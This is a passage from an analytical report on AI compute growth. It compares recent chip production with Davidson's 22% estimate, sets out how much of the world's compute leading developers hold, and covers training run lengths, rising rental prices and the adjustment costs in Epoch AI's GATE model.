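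The latest figures fit that pattern. Total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the year to late 2026, according to Epoch AI. Chip sales, measured by computing power, are now growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush to buy Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI also sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

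These estimates of the stock do not subtract retired chips. That makes little difference while production is growing so quickly, because most of the stock is less than two years old. It would matter more if production levelled off, since a growing share of each year's output would go to replacing worn-out or obsolete chips.

### Davidson's estimate of 22% a year

The *Takeoff speeds report* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how fast chip production could grow after the wake-up if the world expanded it as quickly as possible. Davidson had no direct evidence, so he used four comparisons. The growth rates are continuous.

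| Comparison | Growth a year | Range Davidson took from it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the whole chip industry | 6–18% | 5–20% |
| Revenue of TSMC | 14–29% | 15–30% |
| Munitions production in wartime | 20–45% | 20–30% |
| Time needed to build a chip factory | 14–35% | 10–25% |

Davidson gave the chip industry's revenue the least weight because ordinary demand had limited it, and demand would be much higher after a wake-up. He considered TSMC a better guide. It could grow by taking customers and experts from its rivals, and its revenue had risen 29% a year from 2019 to 2021. But its workforce had grown only 8% a year, and he doubted that output could keep rising 30% a year without faster hiring.

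Munitions production in the Second World War shows how fast an industry can grow when a government wants as much output as possible. Most of the countries examined increased their output by 20 to 45% a year, and the United States increased its output by 80% a year from a low base. Much of this growth came from refitting existing factories, which would not work for advanced chips.

Davidson found that chip factories take two to five years to build. If the expertise at each existing factory could support the construction of one new factory, the number of factories would double in that time. Dividing the natural logarithm of two, 0.69, by two to five years gives a growth rate of 14 to 35% a year. Davidson thought the assumption about sharing expertise was optimistic, so he lowered the range slightly.

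He then averaged the midpoints of the last three ranges (22.5%, 25% and 17.5%) and got about 22%, or roughly 1.25-fold growth in production each year. A true figure below 10% or above 40% would have surprised him. The estimate is for the number of chips, so it leaves out improvements in their computing power.

Comparing it with what happened requires removing those improvements from the growth in computing power. They can reasonably be measured per dollar or per chip. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.3-fold a year, a continuous rate of 26%, and computing power per chip about 1.6-fold a year, or 47%. The per-chip rate is higher because chips have become bigger and more expensive.

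| Growth in 2025, continuous rate | Yearly production | Stock |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | 99% | 110% |
| After removing gains per dollar | 73% | 84% |
| After removing gains per chip | 52% | 63% |
| Davidson's estimate | 22% | 22% |

Even the lowest of these results is more than twice Davidson's estimate and above the 40% that would have surprised him. It also came before anyone could show that AI could automate a large part of the economy, whereas his estimate is for a world making its greatest effort.

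### Why AI chips grew faster

Part of the gap arises because Davidson estimated the world's chips in general, including graphics chips that were not doing AI work, while Epoch AI counts only specialised AI chips. If a factory switches from making other chips to making AI chips, Epoch AI's measure of the stock increases, but Davidson treated such a switch mainly as an increase in the share of the world's compute available for AI training.

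The growth of all advanced chip production is a fairer test of Davidson's 22%. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world made about 2.5 million advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, an increase of 53%, or 43% as a continuous rate. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, production grew by only 30%, or 26% as a continuous rate. The calculation uses one fixed price for each process, so some of the apparent growth may be due to higher prices. On this measure, Davidson's 22% was probably still too low, but not by much.

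The rest of the growth came from taking capacity that had served other buyers. In early 2023, Nvidia's AI chips used very roughly 20,000 wafers a year, according to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). By 2025, the four largest designers were using about 400,000 a year. The later figure covers more companies, but the increase is much too large to have come from new factories. Davidson had noticed that the AI chip market was growing by about 30% a year, but he set this evidence aside because he thought AI chips were probably displacing others. He was right about the displacement, but AI chips made up such a small part of the industry that it could drive very fast growth for years.

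Packaging also expanded much faster than his comparison with chip factories would suggest. TSMC's packaging capacity rose almost fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025, from a very small base. Money was available to pay for all this. The largest cloud companies increased their capital expenditure by about 70% in 2025, enough for computing power to grow about 2.2-fold given a 1.3-fold improvement in price-performance. The rest of the growth in computing power must have come from other buyers or a shift of spending towards chips.

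AI chips cannot displace other chips indefinitely. If AI's use of advanced wafers doubled every year while total supply grew by 25%, its share would rise from 12% in 2025 to about half in 2028, and AI would need more wafers than the world makes by 2030. If AI's use grew by 50% a year instead, it would reach half of the supply in 2033. Once its share stopped rising, AI chip production could grow only about as fast as the industry, and Davidson's 22% might be a good guide after all. That growth rate, combined with the same improvements in chips, would let computing power grow between 1.6-fold and twofold a year.

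TSMC's forecast also points to slower growth than today's. In January 2026 it predicted that its AI chip revenue would grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage each year from 2024 to 2029, MarketBeat reported. If computing power per dollar of that revenue also rose 1.3-fold a year, the total computing power produced would roughly double annually. Higher prices would slow that growth, while more efficient chipmaking would speed it up.

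### Forecasts for 2030 and 2034

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether chip factories could support another six years of fourfold annual growth in training compute. At that rate, the largest training run of 2030 would use about 2×10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4, and would need nearly 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch assumed that a single developer could get at most a fifth of production, so the world would have to make about 100 million.

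They then estimated how much the factories could supply. Packaging capacity had been growing by 30 to 100% a year, and they expected AI chip production to grow at a similar rate. They put the world's output of advanced wafers at 100,000 to 330,000 a month, growing by 5 to 20% a year, and assumed that about a fifth would go into AI chips. They also allowed for competition between developers, for chips used to serve customers, and for training runs of two to nine months.

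Their estimates for the largest number of chips one training run could use in 2030 ranged from 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 100 million, enough for 9×10²⁹ FLOP. If TSMC devoted all of its 5nm and newer capacity to AI chips, the amount of compute could be about ten times larger. That is the most that the supply of logic wafers would allow, ignoring limits on packaging and memory.

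So far, events have supported the forecast. TSMC said it would increase packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026, and it is on course for 63% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2026. Wafer production has risen faster than the researchers expected. Even if factories had to make all 100 million H100-equivalents for the on-trend run in 2030 alone, production would need to grow only 1.5-fold a year from its 2025 level, well below the recent rate.

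The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that chip production is unlikely to stop the largest models from scaling at current rates before 2030 if investment continues. This conclusion is not fully independent, because it relies on the same estimate that one company can hold 10 to 40% of the world's AI chips. A developer with a smaller share would need chip factories to expand considerably faster.

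Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt (2025), in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, identify skilled labour as the main obstacle. They find that all the chips the world can make are unlikely to provide more than 10³⁶ FLOP in total by 2034. CSET's *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* explains that a chip factory needs engineers and experienced technicians with job-specific skills, so a company cannot fill its posts simply by hiring people with the right degrees.

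This limit is very high and leaves room for the current trend to continue. Twenty million H100-equivalents running nonstop at their peak 8-bit speed could perform about 1.3×10³⁰ FLOP in a year. If the stock kept tripling every year until the end of 2034, all the chips together would have performed about 2×10³⁴ FLOP, less than a fortieth of the limit. To reach 10³⁶ FLOP, the stock would have to grow almost fivefold a year for nine years. A shortage of skilled labour might well slow production long before then.

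This ceiling makes it unlikely that more computing alone will lead to full automation. It equals Davidson's median guess for the computing needed to train an AI capable of full automation with 2020 algorithms, so that one training run would use everything the world's chips could do up to 2034. Better algorithms would have to reduce the requirement a great deal, and they have already begun to reduce it.

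AI might also speed up chip production, though none of these forecasts takes this as its main case. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* is an essay by someone who spent more than three years introducing AI into chip factories. It estimates that production of advanced chips is growing by about 14% a year, and that human-level AI could raise this to 17 or 18%. The writer calls the result a guess based on personal experience. If it is roughly right, even very capable AI would have to get most of its extra compute from better chip designs or from a larger share of existing production.

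## How much of the world's AI compute one developer can use

The share of the world's AI compute that a training run takes up is the product of three fractions:

run's share of a year's world compute = developer's share of the world's chips × fraction of its chips on the run × fraction of a year that the run lasts

A developer that has 12% of the world's AI chips and uses a third of them for a three-month training run uses 1% of the world's AI compute for that year. It can enlarge the run by getting a larger share of the world's chips, moving chips from its other work, or training for longer. None of these three fractions can exceed one, so raising them can speed up the growth of training runs only temporarily.

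### Davidson's ceiling

According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, a developer using 30% of the world's chips for four months would reach Davidson's ceiling of a tenth of the world's compute for a year. He calls this "somewhat aggressive", but expects economic incentives to push developers towards pooling compute in big runs.

The figure is a judgement, and other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast assumes that one developer uses 10 to 40% of the world's chips for two to nine months, which implies a ceiling of just under 2% to 30% of a year's global AI compute.

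To work out how far runs were from the ceiling, Davidson used an estimate of the world's compute that Drew Lohn of the think tank CSET had made in about ten hours. If the world's separate graphics chips ran nonstop for a year, they could perform about 2×10²⁸ FLOP. Adding less powerful processors, such as those in phones, raised the total to 2×10²⁹. Davidson thought either figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The ceiling, a tenth of the world's compute, was therefore 2×10²⁷ to 2×10²⁸ FLOP, while PaLM, the largest publicly known run in July 2022, had used about 2×10²⁴. That left room for a run to grow 1,000 to 10,000 times, or 3 to 4 OOMs, without any new chips.

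Davidson expected much of this room to disappear by 2030. He guessed that spending on the largest training run would rise 400-fold and the number of chips in the world about fivefold. The run's share of the world's AI compute would then rise about 80-fold, or about 2 orders of magnitude, leaving room for 1 to 2 more. Better chips would not affect the share, because they benefit the run and the rest of the world equally.

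The room left to scale up training runs once AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks depends on when that happens. Davidson expected that by 2030, $1 billion would buy a training run equivalent to 2×10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks needs less than that, it should arrive before 2030, with 1 to 3 orders of magnitude of room left. If it needs more, it should arrive later, with 1 to 2 orders of magnitude left.

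Davidson gives inconsistent rates for how fast developers would use up this room after the wake-up. Between 2012 and 2018 the share had risen by an OOM every 18 months, but he expected slower growth in future because engineers would have to split each run across many more chips. In the body of the report he guesses an OOM every two years, which he converts to a continuous rate of about 110%, or threefold growth a year. In the summaries he gives 75%, or about 2.1-fold, and he uses this figure in his estimate that spending on the largest run would initially grow 97% a year. A developer with 2 OOMs of room would use it up in about four years at the higher rate and six at the lower. Both rates are well within his uncertainty, since he also found it conceivable that the share could rise by 2 OOMs in a single year, or by only one in four years.

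Grok 4 gives a rough idea of how much larger a share of the world's AI compute one developer could use. When xAI released it in July 2025, about 9 million H100-equivalents were in operation, judging from Epoch AI's figures for chip sales. Running at their peak 8-bit speed for a year, they could have performed about 5.6×10²⁹ FLOP. Training Grok 4 took 5×10²⁶ FLOP, or 0.09% of that. But training never reaches peak speed. If the run used 16-bit arithmetic, which is half as fast, and achieved 35% of peak 16-bit speed, it took the equivalent of about 46,000 H100s running for a year, or 0.5% of the world's AI compute.

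The run was about 20 times below Davidson's ceiling on the second method and 110 times below it on the first, which leaves 1.3 to 2 orders of magnitude of room for growth. Davidson had expected roughly this much room in 2030. The comparison is rough because he counted a wider range of chips than Epoch AI does.

### Which developers have the chips

The largest AI developers share the world's compute with many other users. The best evidence of how much one developer uses comes from OpenAI, which has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses. This rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts power into chips by assuming that each year's new capacity contained the same mix of chips that Nvidia had sold a few months earlier. A server draws about 1,275 watts for each H100 and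 1,833 for each GB200, a newer chip with 2.5 times the computing power. By this method, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025.

The researchers checked this estimate against OpenAI's spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at market rental prices implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The two methods agree less well for 2024, giving 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending. The power figures might also include cooling and other overheads. The researchers thought this unlikely, but it would reduce the power-based estimate for 2025 to just over 1 million.

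The estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of power capacity. This figure may be biased because it comes from a competitor. It also fits poorly with reported spending, since Anthropic would have had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity but spent only 42% as much on cloud computing. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference.

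Google and Meta own enough chips to have led the field, but their AI laboratories do not get all of them. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show users.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the five developers. The shares here are based on an assumed 16 million H100-equivalents in operation.

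| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
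| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% |

In May 2026 Epoch AI had also concluded that the five probably used less than half of the world's compute. The estimates depend on how long owners take to install new chips. If the delay was six months instead of three, only about 12 million H100-equivalents were working, and the five developers' share was 51%. But the cloud company CoreWeave cut its installation time from about three months to weeks during 2025, which makes the longer delay less likely.

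Epoch AI does not break down the rest. The remainder likely includes compute for smaller developers, companies running freely available models, and systems for recommending content, generating video, studying biology or controlling robots.

### How long the leaders can outgrow the world

OpenAI and Anthropic are the developers most likely to take over this remaining compute. Epoch AI illustrates how quickly they could do so by supposing that the two start with 20% between them and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's compute triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

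| Years from the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world compute | 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 84% |

The share doubles in about two and a half years. During the sixth year, the two would be using every AI chip in the world, and their growth would have to fall from fourfold to threefold a year.

The date depends heavily on the difference between the two growth rates. By late 2026, world compute was growing only 2.6-fold a year. If the two leaders continued to quadruple their compute each year, their share would double in 1.6 years and reach 80% in a little over three. They would also reach the limit sooner if other developers grew as quickly. All five developers in the table, starting from a combined 38%, could quadruple their compute each year for only about three and a half years if world compute tripled annually.

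Spending in 2026 suggests that both leaders are still gaining share. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute that year, triple its 2025 total. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025, according to the research firm Sacra.

A developer can also gain share by renting existing chips, even from another frontier developer. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 2% of the AI compute operating worldwide at the end of 2025.

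Much of the remaining compute will be harder to get because other customers have it under long contracts. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that they could put their own needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It had committed between $542 billion and $567 billion to future compute and infrastructure, and had begun leasing data centres directly so that it would depend less on these rivals.

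OpenAI's plans already imply somewhat slower growth. It expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts of power capacity in 2027. If that means 12 by the end of the year, its capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025, down from threefold a year before that. Its computing power will grow faster, since newer chips do more with each watt.

Even a developer that keeps gaining share may not reach Davidson's ceiling. If two developers each held 40% of the world's chips, either would have to use three-quarters of its own chips to put 30% of the world's chips on one run, leaving a quarter for everything else.

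### How a developer divides its compute

Developers today use only a small part of their compute for the final training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that 9.6% of it went to final runs. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released.

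The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai reported their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each company's final training runs by converting the FLOP used into chip-hours and multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Final runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million in research spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train.

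These are shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while engineers fix faults or wait for results, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP performed than of spending.

Inference takes much of the remaining compute. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic put about $4.1 billion of its $6.8 billion in compute spending that year, or 60%, into research and training.

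Together these figures show that one developer's final runs use little of the world's compute. If OpenAI had 12% of the world's compute, used half of that for research, and still gave a tenth of its research compute to final runs, then its final runs together used 0.6% of the world's compute. The estimate for Grok 4 is similar, at 0.5%, although it is for a different company and uses a different method.

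Davidson's ceiling, 10% of a year's world compute, is about 17 times the 0.6% used now. If OpenAI put all its chips on one training run for four months, the run would use 4%, nearly seven times as much as now. To grow by the remaining factor of 2.5, OpenAI would have to raise its share of the world's chips from 12% to 30%. Measured in OOMs, about two-thirds of the possible increase could therefore come from chips OpenAI already has.

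A developer could not use all of that room without hurting itself. Inference brings in the revenue that pays for the chips. Forlini reported that Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. The company could hardly stop serving customers for four months. Cutting experiments would make a large run riskier. Sholto Douglas, who researches reinforcement learning at Anthropic, has said, according to the AI publication Transformer, that developers want to be sure they have the right algorithm before they commit to a large run.

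Other uses may also grow. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanied a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that leading developers will devote more of their compute to automated research and to generating training data.

Still, final training runs could take a larger share of research compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that this shift could let developers keep growing training runs fivefold a year for another one or two years after their total compute slows. If total compute were growing 2.5-fold a year, the share used for training would have to double each year, so a developer starting at 10% of research compute would reach 20% after one year and 40% after two. That seems feasible, and it would delay the effect of a chip shortage on the largest runs, though the shortage would affect experiments sooner.

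### How long a run can last

A developer can also get more compute from the same chips by training for longer. Training runs for frontier language models have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth in training compute to this. But measured in OOMs, the share is about a fifth, because training compute in Epoch's data grew 4.8-fold a year, or 0.68 OOMs, and a 1.4-fold increase is 0.15 OOMs.

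The researchers also calculated how much compute each of 19 models would have received if its chips had trained it for exactly a year. With training length fixed, compute grew 3.2-fold a year, or 0.51 OOMs. By this measure, longer runs accounted for about a quarter of the growth.

They consider runs much longer than a year unlikely under current conditions. If runs keep lengthening at the past rate, they will reach a year in about March 2029. The page gives two 90% ranges for that date, one from February 2028 to November 2030 and the other from 2026 to 2036. A separate Epoch AI analysis finds that runs longer than about nine months are uneconomic and projects that frontier runs will reach that length around 2027.

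Long training runs can achieve less than shorter ones because they tie a developer to old technology. Suppose a developer wants a model by a certain date, and the effective compute it can apply each month grows at a continuous rate *g*. If a run of *L* years uses the same chips and algorithms throughout, its effective compute is proportional to *L* × e^(−*gL*), which is greatest when *L* = 1/*g*. At 110% a year, the rate in Davidson's worked example, the best length is 11 months. At 1.7 OOMs a year, the central estimate for 2026, it is about three months. In practice, developers can add chips and improve their methods during a run, so the best length is probably longer.

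The same calculation suggests that developers would respond to a slowdown by training longer. If spending stopped rising and effective compute grew by about 1.2 OOMs a year, the best length for a training run would rise from three months to about four and a half. Longer runs could offset part of a budget limit, but only once. A developer that now trains for three and a half months would gain 0.4 OOMs of compute by training for nine months and 0.5 by training for a year. Competition to release new models may keep it from training that long.

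### The largest runs since 2025

It is unclear whether the largest training runs have kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that they grow fivefold a year, but it has little data on closed models released after early 2025. Grok 4 was still the largest known run a year after its release. If growth had continued at the estimated rate after Grok 4, the largest run of December 2026 would have used about 4.8×10²⁷ FLOP, nearly ten times as much as Grok 4 did.

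The chips for such a run exist. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At the efficiency used in the estimate for Grok 4, they could perform 4.8×10²⁷ FLOP in about three and a half months. The run would occupy the whole site unless the developer spread it across several, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5.

Larger sites alone will not concentrate the world's compute much. Colossus 2 has 3–4% of the roughly 42 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2026. Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, but if the world's compute grows 2.5-fold by then, Hyperion's share will be about the same. A training run that uses 30% of the world's chips would have to span many sites.

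Developers may also have chosen not to train larger models. Transformer reported that they were using a lot of compute for experiments, and that Grok 4 was not judged much better than smaller models such as GPT-5, although xAI had pretrained it on more data than any earlier model. But OpenAI's total compute more than quadrupled in 2025. If the company kept using the same fraction for final training runs, the compute for those runs grew about as fast, even if outsiders could not see it.

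How much further one developer could scale depends on whether the largest run kept to the trend. If it did, it used about 1% of a year's world compute at the end of 2026, a tenth of Davidson's ceiling. With runs growing fivefold a year and the world's compute 2.5-fold, the largest run would reach the ceiling in early 2030. If no run has used more compute than Grok 4's, the share has fallen to about 0.1%, and a developer that decided to scale up could use 100 times that share before reaching the ceiling.

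## Why more money does not at once buy more compute

A single developer can get more compute quickly by outbidding other users for chips, but buyers as a whole cannot get more until manufacturers produce more chips. If total spending rises faster than chip output, part of the extra money only raises prices.

Suppose buyers spend $100 billion in one year on 5 million chips, or $20,000 each. The next year they spend $200 billion, but factories can make only 30% more chips, or 6.5 million. The average price rises by 54%, to about $30,800. Spending has grown by 0.30 orders of magnitude, but the number of chips has grown by only 0.11. Using spending to measure compute would therefore overstate compute growth by a factor of more than 2.5.

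At the old price, the 6.5 million chips would have cost $130 billion of the $200 billion spent. The other $70 billion goes to chip designers and their suppliers, who may invest some of it in new factories. If output later reaches 10 million chips a year while spending stays at $200 billion, the price returns to $20,000. High prices can therefore lead to more compute, but only if suppliers expect the demand to last and have had time to build.

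### Prices in 2026

By May 2026, the price of renting a GPU (a graphics processing unit, the kind of AI chip that Nvidia sells) had risen about 30% since the start of the year, so the same money rented about 23% fewer hours. Epoch AI considered OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of the increase. The rental price of a given chip normally falls as newer chips offer more computing power per dollar, so the rise probably understates how scarce compute had become.

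Prices kept rising in the autumn. Nebius, which rents out AI chips, raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia models by 17 to 21% from 1 October (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). In November, Nvidia told investors that customers were renewing multi-year rentals of its older Hopper chips, which include the H100, at twice the original price. It also said that rents for the newer B300 had risen more than 60% since launch. Both figures come from a machine-written news summary, DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), and Nvidia has an interest in advertising strong demand.

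Anthropic's deal to rent xAI's data centres shows how much a developer may pay to get compute quickly. If the maximum payment of $15 billion a year covered only Colossus 1, which has 300,000 H100-equivalents, Anthropic would be paying about $5.70 per hour for each H100-equivalent. The deal also includes part of Colossus 2, so the true price is lower, but Epoch AI thinks that price may still include a large premium.

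Memory makers have received much of the extra spending on chips. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of AI chips' component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Total component spending rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase. Memory's share grew partly because newer chips carry more of it, not only because prices rose. If every component's cost were at the far end of its estimated range, memory's share could have been from 42 to 62% in early 2024 and from 54 to 73% in late 2025.

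Despite the shortages, computing power continued to get cheaper to make in 2025. Component spending rose 2.4-fold while the computing power of the chips produced rose 2.7-fold, so the component cost of each unit of computing power fell by about 12%. The usual 1.3-fold yearly improvement in price-performance would have cut it by 23%. The comparison is rough, because the two figures do not cover exactly the same chips.

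In October 2026, TSMC was considering raising its packaging prices by up to 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, though TSMC had not confirmed this. Packaging makes up about 15% of component costs, so even the full increase would raise the cost of a chip's components by only about 3% and do little to reduce demand. TSMC can instead choose which buyers get its limited capacity, and those that get none cannot make their chips.

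### What Davidson's model leaves out

Davidson estimates that chip production could grow 22% a year. He counts chips instead of dollars, so higher prices do not distort this estimate. But he notes in the *Takeoff speeds report* that strong demand for AI chips could raise their price "somewhat" and that he has not analysed by how much.

Prices still matter elsewhere in his model. He expects AI to cost less than a human worker once it can do a task, partly because, when he wrote, it cost only about $10 an hour to rent as much computing power as the human brain has by one common estimate. He also caps spending on a single training run at about $1 trillion. If compute costs 54% more, that budget buys 35% less of it, a loss of 0.19 OOMs.

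Leaving out the price effect therefore makes the crossing look faster than it would be. At higher prices, a developer would reach its budget limit with less compute and would have to pay more to increase its share of the world's chips. Higher prices would also encourage suppliers to expand, but Davidson's 22% already assumes they are expanding about as fast as they can.

The bias is probably modest, since a loss of 0.19 OOMs is about a twentieth of his 4-OOM gap. But if spending doubled each year for three years while output rose only 30% a year, the price would rise 3.6-fold and the loss would reach 0.56 OOMs.

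### Adjustment costs in GATE

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation by Epoch AI, includes a cost for expanding too quickly. In the model, an imaginary planner decides each year how much of the world's output to consume and how much to invest in computing hardware, research and ordinary capital. The more hardware the planner adds in a year, the more each unit costs. Rearranging the paper's equation gives the average cost of a unit, compared with its cost when expansion is very slow:

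cost multiplier = ((*a* × *r* + 1)^*χ* − 1) / (*χ* × *a* × *r*)

Here *r* is the compute added in a year divided by the existing stock, *a* is a timescale in years, and *χ* (chi) sets how steeply costs rise. The default timescale is two years, with a range of one to four. The default for *χ* is 4, with a range of 3 to 5.

| Compute added in a year, as a share of the stock | Cost per unit, compared with very slow expansion |
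|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times |
| 30% | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 3.8 times |
| 100% | 10 times |

With these defaults, a planner who spends enough to double the stock at the slow-expansion price increases it by only 37%. The other 63% of the money goes on adjustment costs. (The paper illustrates a milder case, with a timescale of one year and *χ* equal to 2, by saying that about 70% of the money is lost. Its own equation gives 27%.)

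The timescale comes from VerWey's study of 635 chip-factory projects between 1990 and 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. The exponent is a judgement by the model's designers, who used 2 for ordinary capital and thought the AI chip supply chain must be much harder to expand.

The additions in the formula include replacements for worn-out chips. GATE assumes that 30% of the stock wears out each year, based on failures in the Titan supercomputer, whose GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average. Even keeping the stock constant therefore means adding 30% a year, which costs 2.3 times as much per unit as adding chips very slowly.

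Recent experience suggests that GATE's default costs for rapid expansion are too steep. The world's compute stock tripled in 2025, a continuous growth rate of 110%. In GATE, this counts as adding 140% of the stock in a year, including replacements for worn-out chips, and would make each unit cost about 18.5 times as much as under slow expansion. Nesov estimated that avoidable profits are at most 60% of a training system's cost, so scarcity could have raised prices to at most 2.5 times what they would otherwise have been. The 18.5-fold increase could be right only if slower growth would also have made the chips several times cheaper to produce.

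GATE probably overstates the cost because AI chips could take over capacity that already served other products. Its formula depends only on how fast AI compute grows, so it treats using an existing factory the same as building a new one. Once AI chips use most of the world's advanced chip capacity, expansion could become much more expensive, and GATE's numbers might then be more accurate.

Epoch AI asked outside reviewers to comment on the model. The economist Ben Golub praised it overall but called its assumptions about adjustment costs controversial, though he accepted that such modelling has to start somewhere. He also asked for an explanation of the formula. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said he could not tell whether the model allowed AI to speed up the construction of chip factories. He thought that it in effect ignored superhuman performance,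 and called this kind of assumption "fatal". If he is right, adjustment costs should fall as AI improves, which would matter most towards the end of the crossing.

Despite steep costs, the GATE model at its default settings immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, a result Epoch AI itself called unrealistic. The hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* were astonished that the world economy grows 23% in 2027 in the default scenario. GATE's planner knows in advance that the investment will pay off, unless the user turns on a setting for uncertainty. Real investors lack that certainty and may wait for evidence before spending more.

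### Why larger projects take longer

In a 2025 Epoch AI essay, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued that investors' caution would slow the growth of compute. The second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. A build-out a thousand times larger would cost at least $10 trillion, and the loss would be enormous if AI then earned less than expected. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho expect investors to proceed in stages, perhaps expanding tenfold, releasing the resulting products, and checking the returns before paying for another tenfold expansion.

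Each stage also takes longer than the last. A small developer can rent chips within days, but a very large one has to wait for new data centres, power plants and eventually chip factories to be built. Edelman and Ho estimated the lead time, from planning a project to releasing the model, at different levels of investment.

| Main obstacle | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
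| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From the first row to the last, investment rises 10,000-fold and the lead time grows by 4 to 5 years, or roughly one year per tenfold increase in investment.

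Some of these estimates are deliberately optimistic. The largest American power plants have taken two to six years to build, but the essay uses an estimate of two to three years because demand from AI may remove some of the usual obstacles. Upgrading a chip factory takes about two years because ASML needs 12 to 18 months to deliver its lithography machines, and engineers must then install them and reduce the number of faulty chips. A new factory in the United States typically takes two and a half to three years to construct, and permits can add several more years.

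When the essay appeared, OpenAI had at least $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion in about 2030. With longer lead times, Edelman and Ho expected this to happen around 2035.

The essay's date for the trillion-dollar cluster is less certain than its general argument. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would delay the cluster by less than two years. The essay's delay is longer because lead times accumulate as each stage waits for the one before. Near its end, the essay also suggests that lead times might grow by only four months per tenfold increase "instead of 8 months", although its main estimate is a year.

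Long lead times postpone each project, but they need not slow growth if companies start new projects before earlier ones are finished. If a company starts a larger data centre every six months and each takes two years to build, a larger one will open every six months after the first two years. Growth slows if lead times keep lengthening, or if investors wait to see the returns from one project before funding another.

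Edelman and Ho mention several ways they could be wrong. Better tests of AI might let investors predict returns before a product is released. Companies can apply for permits before they have raised the money. A government could pay to speed up construction, and AI and robots might eventually speed it up too. xAI had already built the first part of Colossus in 122 days, when a project of that size normally takes one to two years.

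### Building speeds and spending in 2026

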